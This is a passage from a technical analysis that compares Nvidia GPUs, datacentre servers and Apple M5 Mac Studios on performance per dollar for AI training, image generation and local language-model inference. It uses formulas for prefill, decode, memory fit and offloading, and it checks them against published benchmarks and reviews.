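| PC with RTX 5070 Ti | 31 | 59–73% | 19–23 |
| PC with RTX 5090 | 26 | 59–73% | 15–19 |
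| H100 server, per GPU | 25–30 | 50–70% | 13–21 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max, 32 cores | 19–23 | 42–50% | 8–11 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 60 cores | 16–20 | 42–50% | 7–10 |

The range for Nvidia's consumer cards comes from the two phases of Puro-2B, and assumes that the RTX 5070 Ti does as well as the RTX 5090. The H100's upper figure is the 70% that Luo and colleagues assume when estimating other teams' costs. Its lower figure is close to the 52% that the developers of YuLan-Mini, a similar-sized model, reported on 48 A800s, a version of the A100.

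An RTX 5090 PC has only a small lead over the M5 Max Mac Studio in peak performance per dollar, but after the correction it delivers roughly 1.4 to 2.3 times as much training per dollar. Training in FP8 would widen the gap, because Apple's matrix units don't support it. The RTX 5070 Ti does even better than the RTX 5090, but its 16 GB of memory holds only about 1 billion weights when training in FP32 with AdamW. The H100 and the RTX 5090 remain too close to rank.

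### Image generation

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and run the whole picture through the same network repeatedly, removing a little of the noise each time. Each pass multiplies large matrices, so image generation is usually compute-bound.

Apple's test supports this. With MLX, an M5 generated a 1,024 × 1,024 image with a 4-bit version of FLUX-dev more than 3.8 times as fast as an M4 (Apple doesn't say how long either took). The M5 has 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4 and about four times the peak AI compute, so the speedup is close to the increase in compute.

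Comparisons between Macs and Nvidia cards are less consistent. A hobbyist posting in the MacRumors forum thread *m4m and m3u for image generation speed sd flux etc* ran the same prompt and settings on an M4 Max and an RTX 4090 in April 2025. Each picture took about 42 seconds on the Mac and 11 on the Nvidia card. Apple says the M5 Max is up to 3.5 times as fast as the M4 Max at this kind of work. At that speed, it would take about 12 seconds, nearly matching the RTX 4090.

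That is probably too optimistic. The RTX 4090's BF16 peak is about 165 TFLOPS, 2.6 times the M5 Max's estimated 64 and about 11 times the M4 Max's. Yet the card was only 3.8 times as fast as the M4 Max in the forum test, so much of the work probably ran outside its Tensor Cores. That work would not run on the M5's Neural Accelerators either, so the M5 Max would gain less than in Apple's best case.

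AppleInsider's *M5 Ultra Mac Studio's GPU keeps up with graphics cards* (2026) reports that the M5 Ultra matches cards like the RTX 5080 in early graphics and AI benchmarks. Their peak figures are also similar, at about 127 TFLOPS for the full M5 Ultra and 112.6 for the RTX 5080. A complete PC with an RTX 5080 costs about $3,800, while the cheapest M5 Ultra Mac Studio costs $5,499, so the PC would generate at least 45% more pictures per dollar.

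Number formats can increase the PC's lead. In Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio*, the standard FLUX.2 Klein workflow failed on an M4 Max because it used FP8, which the Mac's GPU apparently didn't support. The reviewer switched to an FP16 version, and the Mac took longer than the Radeon 8060S, a GPU built into some AMD processors.

Apple's GPUs also lack FP4 arithmetic, so they cannot match the 2.9-fold gain it gave the RTX 5090 in Nvidia's FLUX.1-dev test. For an image model that works well in FP4, an RTX 5090 PC at November prices could therefore generate three to four times as many images per dollar as an M5 Max Mac Studio, if both machines reach the same share of their BF16 or FP16 peak.

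## Adjusting for language models that fit in memory

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode for a single user. A buyer therefore needs FLOPS per dollar to compare machines for prefill and bandwidth per dollar to compare them for decode. If the model fits in the machine's fast memory, a short formula for each phase converts these limits into waiting times.

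### Prefill time

At about two FLOP per weight per token, the time to read a prompt is:

**Prefill time ≈ 2 × parameters × prompt tokens ÷ sustained FLOPS**

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, or weights, so processing a 4,000-token prompt, about six pages of English, takes 2 × 27 billion × 4,000 = 216 trillion FLOP. An M5 Pro sustained about 27 TFLOPS on this model in tests by Waschkowski and colleagues, so it would process the prompt in about eight seconds.

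*SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. Its tests ran a newer model of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, on another M5 Pro with prompts that averaged 4,300 tokens. The formula predicts a wait of 8.6 seconds, and the median waits with three different programs ranged from 6.6 to 8.1 seconds.

The formula works less well for very short prompts, because fixed start-up time is a larger share of the total. With the MLX library, the M5 Pro processed a 128-token prompt at 305 tokens a second and a 2,048-token prompt at 486.

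### Decode speed

To write one token, the computer has to read the model's weights from memory, which sets an upper limit on speed:

**Decode speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

At 4 bits each, 27 billion weights take 13.5 GB. Quantised files also store scaling factors for each small block of weights, which brings the total to roughly 15 GB. The M5 Pro has up to 307 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Apple (2026), so it can generate at most 307 ÷ 15 ≈ 20 tokens a second. Waschkowski and colleagues measured 15.4 with llama.cpp, 18.1 with their own program and 18.4 with MLX, which is 75% to 90% of the limit.

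The formula also works at 8 bits, where the weights take about 29 GB and the limit is 10.6 tokens a second. Two of the programs Zhang and colleagues tested on Qwen3.8-27B generated 9.2 and 9.6 tokens a second.

The RTX 5090 falls further short of its limit than the M5 Pro. Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* reports an average of 52.1 tokens a second on one card with a 5-bit version of the model, and a longer test by Hessling averaged 55.3. The file is 19 GB, so the limit is 94 tokens a second, and the card reached less than 60% of it. Reading the weights would take 11 of the 18 milliseconds the card spent on each token, and 49 of the 55 milliseconds the M5 Pro spent. The remaining time is similar on both machines, at 6 to 8 milliseconds, but it is a larger share of the total on the card because the card's memory is faster.

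The bytes read per token also grow during a conversation, because the computer has to read back its stored data about earlier tokens, called the KV cache. Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* that the cache of Qwen3-4B grows from 0.15 GB at 1,024 tokens to 4.8 GB at 32,768. The model's 4-bit weights take only about 2.3 GB, so the decode limit falls by about two-thirds over that range. Gemma-3-4B's cache reaches just 0.8 GB at the same length, because most of its layers look back over only the last 1,024 tokens.

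### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative sets of weights, called experts, in each layer. A small router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts have to be in memory because any of them may be needed next, but the computer reads and multiplies only the chosen ones.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits it fills about 20 GB of memory, more than the 27-billion-weight model, but the computer reads only about 1.7 GB per token. On the M5 Pro, it generated 63 to 111 tokens a second, four to six times as many as the 27-billion-weight model. The formula gives a limit of about 180 tokens a second. The measured speeds are well below that because each token takes so little time that work other than reading weights makes up a larger share of it.

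Prefill is also faster, because each token uses only the active weights. The M5 Pro processed 2,788 prompt tokens a second with the mixture-of-experts model and 497 with the 27-billion-weight model. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit machines with a lot of memory and moderate speed, such as most Macs.

### Evidence that the limits are separate

The base M5 has over four times the M4's peak AI compute but only 28% more memory bandwidth. If arithmetic limits prefill and bandwidth limits decode, the M5 should speed up prefill more than decode. Apple tested the two chips in MacBook Pros with 24 GB of memory each, using 4,096-token prompts and 128-token answers.

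| Model | First token, M5 vs M4 | Decode, M5 vs M4 | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, BF16 | 3.6× | 1.27× | 4.4 GB |
| Qwen3-8B, BF16 | 3.6× | 1.24× | 17.5 GB |
| Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | 4.0× | 1.24× | 5.6 GB |
| Qwen3-14B, 4-bit | 4.1× | 1.19× | 9.2 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b, 4-bit | 3.3× | 1.24× | 12.1 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit | 3.5× | 1.25× | 17.3 GB |

Time to first token, which is nearly all prefill, improved by almost as much as peak compute did. Decode improved by 19% to 27%, just under the increase in bandwidth.

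In *M5 Apple Silicon*, Weinbach (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on the same M5 with two versions of MLX, one that did not use the Neural Accelerators and a preliminary one that did. On a 19,121-token prompt, the preliminary version raised prefill from 158 to 579 tokens a second, but decode only from 8.2 to 8.65. On a 32,008-token prompt, its prefill speed fell to 453 tokens a second. The prefill formula does not predict this slowdown because it leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with the earlier ones, which takes more computation per token as the prompt grows.

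Quantisation has the opposite effect to the Neural Accelerators, speeding up generation but not prompt processing. On the M5 Pro, Llama-3.2-3B generated 137 tokens a second at 4 bits and 80 at 8 bits, but processed a 1,024-token prompt at about 4,400 tokens a second in both formats. The smaller weights took less time to fetch, while the amount of multiplication stayed the same.

Shrinking the weights further does not always make a model faster. Benazir and Lin found that a 2-bit model could be faster than a 1-bit one on Apple's chips, because the GPU has to unpack the weights before using them, and at very low precision unpacking them takes longer than reading them from memory.

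### How much software changes the result

The most detailed measurements of software on the M5 come from Waschkowski and colleagues at Base Compute, which makes the BaseRT program. They compared BaseRT with llama.cpp and MLX on one M5 Pro with 48 GB of memory, using 15 combinations of model and number format and averaging five runs of each test.

| Model and prompt length | BaseRT | MLX | llama.cpp |
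|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B, 8-bit, 2,048 tokens | 16,264 | 12,355 | 2,547 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit, 128 tokens | 2,478 | 639 | 1,280 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit, 2,048 tokens | 3,834 | 2,676 | 1,740 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4-bit, 2,048 tokens | 497 | 486 | 385 |

The figures are prompt tokens read per second. BaseRT was 6.4 times as fast as llama.cpp on a small model, but only 1.3 times as fast on the 27-billion-weight model. Its lead over MLX also shrank as prompts got longer. Decode speeds differed much less. BaseRT was between 1.02 and 1.75 times as fast as llama.cpp, and MLX was slightly faster than BaseRT on two of the larger models.

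Even llama.cpp must have used the Neural Accelerators on the large model. At 385 tokens a second it was doing about 21 TFLOPS of useful work, while Zakharko's estimates imply that the ordinary units of a 20-core M5 Pro could do at most about 15 in FP16. The remaining differences probably come from how well each program's kernels use the accelerators. BaseRT's developers presumably tuned their own program more carefully than its rivals, so its figures are a better guide to what the chip can do, and the MLX and llama.cpp figures to what most people will get.

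### Attempts to get around the bandwidth limit

Speculative decoding is designed to make decode use more arithmetic and less bandwidth. A small model, or a simple lookup in earlier text, predicts the next several tokens. The main model then checks the predictions in one pass, so a single read of its weights can yield several tokens. Speedups in published tests on Nvidia's server GPUs range from two to six times.

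Yemets and colleagues tried six versions of the method on an M2 Pro and an M3 Ultra, and none made the whole job faster. On the M3 Ultra, one version, DFlash, averaged 2.6 accepted guesses per pass, but decoding slowed from 157 to 60 tokens a second because guessing and checking took longer than the reads they saved. Neither chip has Neural Accelerators, which could make checking much faster on an M5, and Waschkowski and colleagues suggest combining them with the method.

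Speculative decoding has also been troublesome on Nvidia's consumer cards. Hessling had planned to use it to reach 85 to 120 tokens a second on the RTX 5090, but every version he tried ran into a software problem, so he used ordinary decoding instead.

Yemets and colleagues had more success when they discarded part of the KV cache. With a 4,096-token prompt and a 256-token answer, the best method made Qwen3-4B run 1.6 to 1.75 times as fast on three Macs but no faster on an RTX 4090. They did not measure how much discarding the data harmed the answers.

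### Bandwidth per dollar

Bandwidth per dollar is memory bandwidth divided by price. Dividing GB/s by thousands of dollars gives megabytes per second per dollar. For a complete PC with an RTX 5090 at November prices:

**1,792 ÷ 8.2 = 219 MB/s per dollar**

For Macs, the bandwidth and price have to come from the same configuration. MacRumors' *2025 vs. 2026 Mac Studio Buyer's Guide* (2026) lists the $2,499 M5 Max at 614 GB/s, but the specifications on Apple's *Mac Studio* page give that figure only for the 40-core GPU. The 32-core version in the $2,499 machine has 460 GB/s. Using the higher figure would overstate the machine's bandwidth per dollar by a third and put it ahead of the RTX 5090 PC.

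Both versions of the M5 Ultra have 1,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The $5,499 model has 64 GPU cores, not the 60 assumed in the earlier estimates, so its peak is about 96 to 115 TFLOPS.

The table applies both formulas to a 4-bit model with 27 billion weights. The prefill times are for a 4,000-token prompt at peak speed, and the decode limits assume 15 GB read per token, so real machines will be slower at both prefill and decode. The datacentre rows use 2025 module prices plus 25% to 50% for the server, and assume the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 in BF16.

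| Machine | Prefill, best case | Decode limit (tokens/s) | FLOPS per dollar (billions) | Bandwidth per dollar (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with RTX 5090, $8,200 | 1.0 s | 119 | 26 | 219 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max, 32 cores, $2,499 | 4.2 s | 31 | 19–23 | 184 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 64 cores, $5,499 | 2.1 s | 80 | 17–21 | 218 |
| H100 server, per GPU | 0.2 s | 223 | 25–30 | 86–103 |
| GB300 server, per GPU | 0.1 s | 533 | 40–48 | 127–152 |

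The M5 Max with 40 GPU cores has a decode limit of 41 tokens a second. An RTX 5070 Ti does not appear because its 16 GB of memory would leave almost no room for the KV cache.

The M5 Ultra matches the RTX 5090 PC in bandwidth per dollar but has fewer FLOPS per dollar. The H100 roughly matches the RTX 5090 PC in FLOPS per dollar but has less than half its bandwidth per dollar, so it is a poor choice for a single user's chat.

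The tie depends on the price of the RTX 5090. At Nvidia's list price of $1,999, a PC with the card would cost about $3,600 and deliver 498 MB/s per dollar, more than twice the M5 Ultra's figure. If the card's price rose above about $8,100, the PC would deliver less per dollar than even the M5 Max.

Memory upgrades lower a Mac's bandwidth per dollar, just as they lower its FLOPS per dollar. The $9,499 M5 Ultra with 256 GB delivers 126 MB/s per dollar. Laptops also do worse than desktops. The cheapest MacBook Pro with an M5 Max, which has the slower 460 GB/s memory, delivered 128 MB/s per dollar at its March price of $3,599, before Apple raised prices in June.

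The M5 Ultra could have a small advantage in performance per dollar in practice, since the RTX 5090 falls further short of its limit than the M5 Pro does. If the M5 Ultra spent the same 6 to 8 milliseconds per token on top of reading the weights, it would write 42 to 46 tokens a second with Hessling's 19 GB file, against 52 to 55 on the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 PC would then be 13% to 31% faster but cost 49% more. *Silicon Showdown* supports a speed gap of about this size. In its tests, an RTX 5090 wrote 265 tokens a second and an M3 Ultra wrote 155, which scales to about 227 at the M5 Ultra's bandwidth.

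### Weighing the two ratios

Which ratio matters more depends on how long the prompt is relative to the answer. On the M5 Pro, writing one token with Qwen3.6-27B takes as long as reading about 27 tokens. Decode therefore takes most of the time unless the prompt is more than about 27 times as long as the answer. On an RTX 5090, the break-even point is closer to 50 if prefill reaches 70% of the card's peak.

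When a person types short questions and reads long answers, the ratio of prompt to answer length is far below either figure, so bandwidth per dollar is the better way to rank machines. Software agents, which call a model repeatedly while working on a task, are closer to break-even because they send long instructions and documents and get short replies. Yemets and colleagues based their test on local chat and tool use, with prompts averaging 1,776 tokens and answers of about 60, a ratio of 30 to 1. The ratio was at least 17 to 1 for the agent prompts in the *SiliconBench* tests.

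Software can avoid much of the prefill in a long conversation by keeping the KV cache between messages and processing only the new text. Yemets and colleagues found that this cut the total time for the ninth turn of a conversation by 57%. Caching makes FLOPS matter less in long conversations, but it doesn't help with a new document.

### Serving many requests at once

Batching, or decoding for many users at once, spreads each read of the weights over all the requests in the batch, but each added request needs more arithmetic.

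On an RTX 5090, reading 15 GB of weights takes 8.4 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.26 milliseconds at BF16 peak speed. With 32 requests in the batch, the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. Larger batches produce no more tokens per second because arithmetic then limits the speed. The same calculation gives about 24 requests for the 64-core M5 Ultra and 82 for an H100, so the H100 has the most to gain from batching.

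Machines running large batches should therefore rank by FLOPS per dollar. The RTX 5090 PC matches the M5 Ultra on bandwidth per dollar but has 1.2 to 1.5 times its FLOPS per dollar. That ratio doubles if the software can switch from FP16 arithmetic with FP32 running totals to either FP8 arithmetic or FP16 totals, neither of which gives Apple's chips a similar gain.

Memory can prevent a machine from reaching these batch sizes, because every request needs its own KV cache. In Hessling's longer test, the 19 GB model, the data for one 65,536-token conversation and working space used 22.1 GB of the RTX 5090's memory. The card would have room for about four conversations of that length. An H100 or an M5 Ultra can hold many more.

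Efficient batching also needs good software, since requests arrive at different times and have different lengths. The standard technique, continuous batching, removes finished requests from the batch after every token and adds waiting ones, so no request has to wait for the slowest. vLLM, a popular open-source program for Nvidia GPUs, works this way. According to *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025), no program for Apple's chips matched vLLM in November 2025.

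Barrios (2026), in *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon*, added continuous batching to MLX and tested it on an M4 Max. With 16 simultaneous requests, total output rose 3.7-fold, from 441 to 1,642 tokens a second, on a model with 0.6 billion weights. It rose only 2.6-fold on a model with 8 billion weights, which Barrios attributes to saturated memory bandwidth.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine programs on an M5 Pro with 64 GB of memory. With Qwen3-0.6B, only vllm-metal, a version of vLLM for Apple chips, more than doubled its output on both chat and agent prompts when the number of requests rose from 1 to 16. They also ran the tests on Nvidia's DGX Spark, whose processor and GPU share 128 GB of memory. The table shows the fastest program on each machine at 16 requests and its total tokens per second across all requests.

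| Model and prompts | M5 Pro, 1 request | M5 Pro, 16 requests | DGX Spark, 1 request | DGX Spark, 16 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 101 | 456 | 95 | 935 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, agent | 76 | 297 | 79 | 684 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, chat | 24 | 152 | 17 | 239 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, agent | 21 | 64 | 16 | 226 |

With one request, the Mac was at least as fast as the DGX Spark in every row but one, where it was slightly slower. With 16, the DGX Spark produced 1.6 to 3.6 times as many tokens as the Mac. Both hardware and software contributed to its lead, and the test cannot separate their effects. The test also provides little information about price, but it shows that a ranking based on single-user speed can reverse under load.

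Some of the Mac programs handled requests of different lengths badly. One of them, mlx_lm, pads every request to the length of the longest. When Zhang and colleagues sent it prompts of 30,000, 5,000 and 10 tokens together, 61% of the positions it processed were padding. On a Mac with 32 GB, the wasted memory forced the operating system to compress data, and the job took 2.5 times as long as running the prompts one after another. On a Mac with 64 GB, the slowdown was negligible.

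None of these tests covers an M5 Max or M5 Ultra, and the results for larger models are less encouraging. With agent prompts and an 8-bit Qwen3.8-27B, going from one request to four raised the M5 Pro's total output by only 24% to 33%, depending on the program. Much of the time went on reading the long prompts (prefill), which batching speeds up little because this step already keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy.

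## Adjusting for models too large for a graphics card

The formulas for prefill and decode work only when the whole model fits in fast memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, and many open models need far more. Moving a quarter of a model out of video memory can cut the card's speed by 95%, so a buyer should check that a model fits before comparing FLOPS or bandwidth.

### The fit test

**Memory needed = parameters × bytes per weight + KV cache**

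Because quantised files also hold scaling factors, a 4-bit file takes about 0.56 bytes per weight and an 8-bit file about 1.06. The cache grows with the conversation:

**KV cache = tokens × layers × numbers stored per layer × 2 bytes**

A common design stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. With 80 layers, as in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each token takes 328 KB, and a conversation of 32,768 tokens takes 10.7 GB. The table is for a conversation of that length, with 36 layers for the 8-billion-parameter model and 64 for the 30-billion-parameter one. It uses a flat 10 GB for the two largest models. All sizes are in gigabytes.

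| Parameters | 4-bit weights | With cache | Memory size that holds it | 8-bit weights | With cache | Memory size that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.5 | 9 | 32 | 8.5 | 13 | 32 |
| 30 billion | 17 | 25 | 32 | 32 | 40 | 96 |
| 70 billion | 39 | 50 | 96 | 74 | 85 | 96 (card), 256 (Mac) |
| 427 billion | 240 | 250 | 512 | 454 | 464 | 512, barely |
| 743 billion | 418 | 428 | 512 | 789 | 799 | none |

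The last two rows are the sizes of MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2, two open models. Pinggy, a company that helps people share local servers online, lists their 4-bit versions at about 240 GB and 418 GB, which matches the formula. It lists a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters at 404 GB, 7% above the formula, probably because the file keeps some layers at higher precision.

Some newer models have much smaller caches. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026) lists an owner's tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in which peak memory rose only from 180 GB to 186 GB as the prompt grew from about 1,000 to 200,000 tokens.

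On machines with unified memory, models can't use all of it because the operating system and other programs share the pool. A 64 GB machine with Nvidia's GB10 chip has 58.8 GB for models, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). Macs also cap the GPU's share. The hardware site the AI bench puts the default cap at 67%, or about 64 GB on a 96 GB Mac, so that Mac can't comfortably run a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, although a 96 GB graphics card can. The owner can raise the cap with a system command.

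### What happens when a model does not fit

Software has two ways to run a model that overflows the card. It can keep some weights in the computer's main memory and send them to the GPU over PCIe for each token, or it can have the ordinary processor compute those layers itself. Either way, part of every token comes from a much slower path:

**Time per token = bytes in VRAM ÷ VRAM bandwidth + bytes outside ÷ bandwidth of the slow path**

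Llama 3.3 70B takes about 40 GB at 4 bits. If 30 GB stays on an RTX 5090, the card reads that part in 17 milliseconds. The other 10 GB takes 156 milliseconds over fifth-generation PCIe at 64 GB/s. At 173 milliseconds per token, the model can generate at most 5.8 tokens a second, compared with 45 if all 40 GB were in VRAM. Over an older PCIe connection at 32 GB/s, the limit is 3.0.

VRAM is 28 times as fast as PCIe, so moving less than 4% of the weights off the card is enough to halve its speed.

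*Silicon Showdown* measured almost exactly this case and got 2.3 tokens a second with 25% of the model off the card. That is 435 milliseconds per token, as if the weights off the card were being read at only 24 GB/s. The study attributes the slowness to PCIe, but llama.cpp, the program it used, normally runs those layers on the CPU and sends only small intermediate results over PCIe. The CPU and its memory are therefore the more likely bottleneck, and a faster PCIe slot would probably not have helped much.

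### The *Silicon Showdown* tests

Abdurrahman Javat and Allan Kazakov of Bahcesehir University in Istanbul published the study in May 2026. They tested six Nvidia GPUs, from a 4 GB laptop chip to the RTX 5090, and six Macs, from an 8 GB M1 to an M3 Ultra with 96 GB. In every test, they requested a 256-token answer to a prompt of about 16, 300 or 496 tokens. They discarded two warm-up runs and averaged the next three.

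On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the RTX 5090 was 70% ahead of the M3 Ultra. An 8-billion-parameter model ran on the RTX 5090 at 151 tokens a second in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, and at 92 in BF16. That gain depended on a software setting, because the 4-bit version ran at only 93 tokens a second with the older of two engines in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM program.

Three larger models tested capacity. The table gives generation speeds for the longest prompt.

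| Model | Machine | Format | Share off the card | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30 billion, mixture of experts | RTX 5090 | 6-bit | none | 151.3 |
| | M3 Ultra | 4-bit | none | 55.0 |
| | M4 Pro | 4-bit | none | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | RTX 5090 | 3-bit | none | 46.5 |
| | RTX 5090 | 4-bit | 25% | 2.3 |
| | M3 Ultra | 4-bit | none | 13.1 |
| | M4 Pro | 4-bit | none | 5.1 |
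| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion, mixture of experts | RTX 5090 | 2-bit | none | 76.1 |
| | RTX 5090 | 4-bit | 28% | 4.7 |
| | M3 Ultra | 4-bit | none | 49.1 |
| | M4 Pro | 4-bit | none | 52.3 |

Javat and Kazakov conclude that the RTX 5090 is up to three times as fast as Macs on models that fit in its memory, and that Macs can run 70- and 80-billion-parameter models at 4 bits without offloading. The speed comparison probably understates the card's lead, because the card ran GLM at 6 bits and the Macs ran it at 4. An M2 Max with 32 GB ran out of memory on both of the largest models, so a Mac can run them only if it has enough unified memory.

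For the 70-billion-parameter model, speed on the Macs followed memory bandwidth. The M3 Ultra has three times the M4 Pro's bandwidth and was 2.6 times as fast. With Qwen3-Next, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion weights per token, the M4 Pro was slightly faster. The study suggests that the M3 Ultra loses time passing data between its two joined chips, and that newer cores help the M4 Pro. The M5 Ultra also joins two chips, so its bandwidth may give it less of an advantage on mixture-of-experts models.

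The offloaded Qwen3-Next result is hard to explain. At 4 bits the model reads about 1.7 GB per token, and 28% of that is under half a gigabyte, which even a slow path should deliver in about 20 milliseconds. But at 4.7 tokens a second, each token took 213 milliseconds. (The study's text gives 8.1 tokens a second for the same test.) Bandwidth can't account for the delay at either speed, and slow calculation on the processor or poor software settings are more likely causes. The study moved whole layers off the card. Keeping the attention steps on the GPU and moving only the experts might lose much less speed, so this one result shouldn't rule out offloading for mixture-of-experts models.

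The study also reports that the M3 Ultra generated up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as the RTX 5090. That looks too high. Even if the RTX 5090 drew its maximum of about 575 watts while generating 265 tokens a second, the Mac would have had to generate its 155 on about 15 watts. At 70 watts, the AI bench's figure for an M3 Ultra running a 70-billion-parameter model, the Mac would generate about five times as many tokens per joule as the card. The study's measurement probably missed part of the Mac's power consumption.

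None of the Macs in the study had Neural Accelerators, which would have sped up prefill, but the study's prompts were too short for prefill to matter much. If decode speed scales with memory bandwidth, the M5 Ultra, at 1,200 GB/s, would run Llama 3.3 70B at about 19 tokens a second, compared with 13.1 on the M3 Ultra.

### Reviews of the M5 Ultra

The M5 Ultra Mac Studio that reviewers received in September 2026 had 256 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found it faster than the DGX Spark, which uses the GB10, and a PC with AMD's Threadripper workstation processor. Tom's Hardware criticised the price of upgrades; its test machine, with the top chip and 4 TB of storage, cost $12,299. De Looper (2026), in *Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) Review*, gives a price of $10,799 for the version with the 36-core processor and 256 GB of memory.

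The M5 Ultra has 4.4 times the GB10's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, but the difference in practice tends to be smaller than such ratios suggest. Tom's Hardware found in July that the previous M4 Max, with twice the GB10's bandwidth, generated only 27% to 82% more tokens per second, depending on the model. Tom's Hardware also found that the GB10 read prompts so much faster that it used less energy on a long job with gpt-oss-120b. The M5's Neural Accelerators should narrow that gap in prompt-reading speed.

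Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, compared the machine with an M3 Ultra and a gaming PC. He judged that the PC's RTX 5090 was still faster because of its memory bandwidth, but preferred the Mac because it was smaller, cooler and quieter.

Owners have since published more detailed figures for large models. RigBase tested a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with weights of roughly 2 bits on a 64-core M5 Ultra with 256 GB of memory.

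| Prompt length (tokens) | Wait for first token | Generation (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.2 s | 28 |
| 4,096 | 6.6 s | 108 |
| 8,192 | 7.0 s | 51 |
| 32,768 | 18.4 s | 114 |
| 131,072 | 63.9 s | 92 |
| 200,000 | 101.6 s | 93 |

The generation speeds vary because the software used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model itself predicts several tokens ahead. Its speed depends on how many predictions are correct, and code is easier to predict than most prose, so other kinds of text may generate more slowly. The waits before an answer begins are a better guide to daily use. An agent that reads a 200,000-token project from scratch would take nearly two minutes to start answering, although caching avoids most of that wait on later turns.

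Models at higher precision also ran well. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) lists 96.5 tokens a second for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next at 6 bits with 128,000 tokens of context, using 156 GB of memory. Tencent's Hy4 Flash generated 52 to 56 tokens a second at 4 bits, using 131 GB, according to RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 80-core 256GB (oMLX oQ4h + MTP)* (2026). All of these sessions used multi-token prediction, so they don't show how fast the hardware is without it.

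Tsai (2026), in *Mac Studio 2026*, quotes Viticci's August estimate that the M5 Ultra might exceed 120 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Flash. He had multiplied the 35 he got on an M3 Ultra by four and rounded down. The fourfold gain was Apple's figure for compute, which mainly affects prefill. Bandwidth had risen by only 46%, which would give about 51 tokens a second. The tests of V4.1 mostly fell between 51 and 120, with help from guessing ahead.

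### Several graphics cards

A PC with two RTX 5090s has 64 GB of video memory and costs about $14,800 at November prices. Software usually splits the model by pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on each card. The cards exchange only a few kilobytes per token, so the slow PCIe link has little effect on speed. Because the cards work in turn, a single user gets more memory capacity but no more bandwidth.

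The single RTX 5090 in *Silicon Showdown* read about 1,300 GB/s from memory while running the 3-bit version of Llama 3.3, which takes up about 27 GB. At that rate, two cards would generate about 32 tokens a second with the 40 GB version.

Cheaper cards offer more memory for the money. Four RTX 5070 Ti cards also have 64 GB and would cost about $6,400, including $1,600 for a host. The real price would be higher, because $1,600 covers a host for only one card. Each card has half the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth, so the speed limit for Llama 3.3 at 4 bits falls from 45 tokens a second to 22.

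### A workstation card

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory on one card and the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090. CraftRigs, a site for PC builders, gave its price as about $8,500 in April 2026. A host brings the total to $10,100, and the card's price has probably risen since.

It is the fastest of these options for a model that fits in 96 GB. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compared it with a 128 GB M5 Max on gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion parameters.

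| Context | M5 Max, prompt | PRO 6000, prompt | M5 Max, generation | PRO 6000, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1,325 | 6,512 | 87.9 | 221.3 |
| 16,000 tokens | 2,710 | 5,721 | 76.0 | 193.2 |
| 32,000 tokens | 2,537 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 178.5 |

Speeds are in tokens per second. The card generated text 2.5 to 2.8 times as fast as the Mac, close to the 2.9-fold difference in bandwidth. The Mac's lead-in time probably explains its low prompt speed at 4,000 tokens. On Qwen3.5-122B at 4 bits, another model of similar size, the card was only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast at generation.

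### Macs, alone and linked

Apple sells no M5 Ultra Mac Studio with between 96 GB and 256 GB of memory, so someone whose model needs 100 GB has to pay an extra $4,000 for the 256 GB machine. A 512 GB version was due in late October 2026. In August, Viticci guessed that it would cost more than $20,000, which would give at most 26 GB per $1,000, slightly less than the 256 GB machine. Buyers in November faced a wait of 13 to 15 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*.

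Models too large for one Mac can run on several. As with graphics cards, pipeline parallelism adds no speed for one user. Tensor parallelism lets all the Macs work at once, but they must exchange results about twice per layer, or about 160 times per token for an 80-layer model, so the delay before each exchange matters more than the cable's bandwidth.

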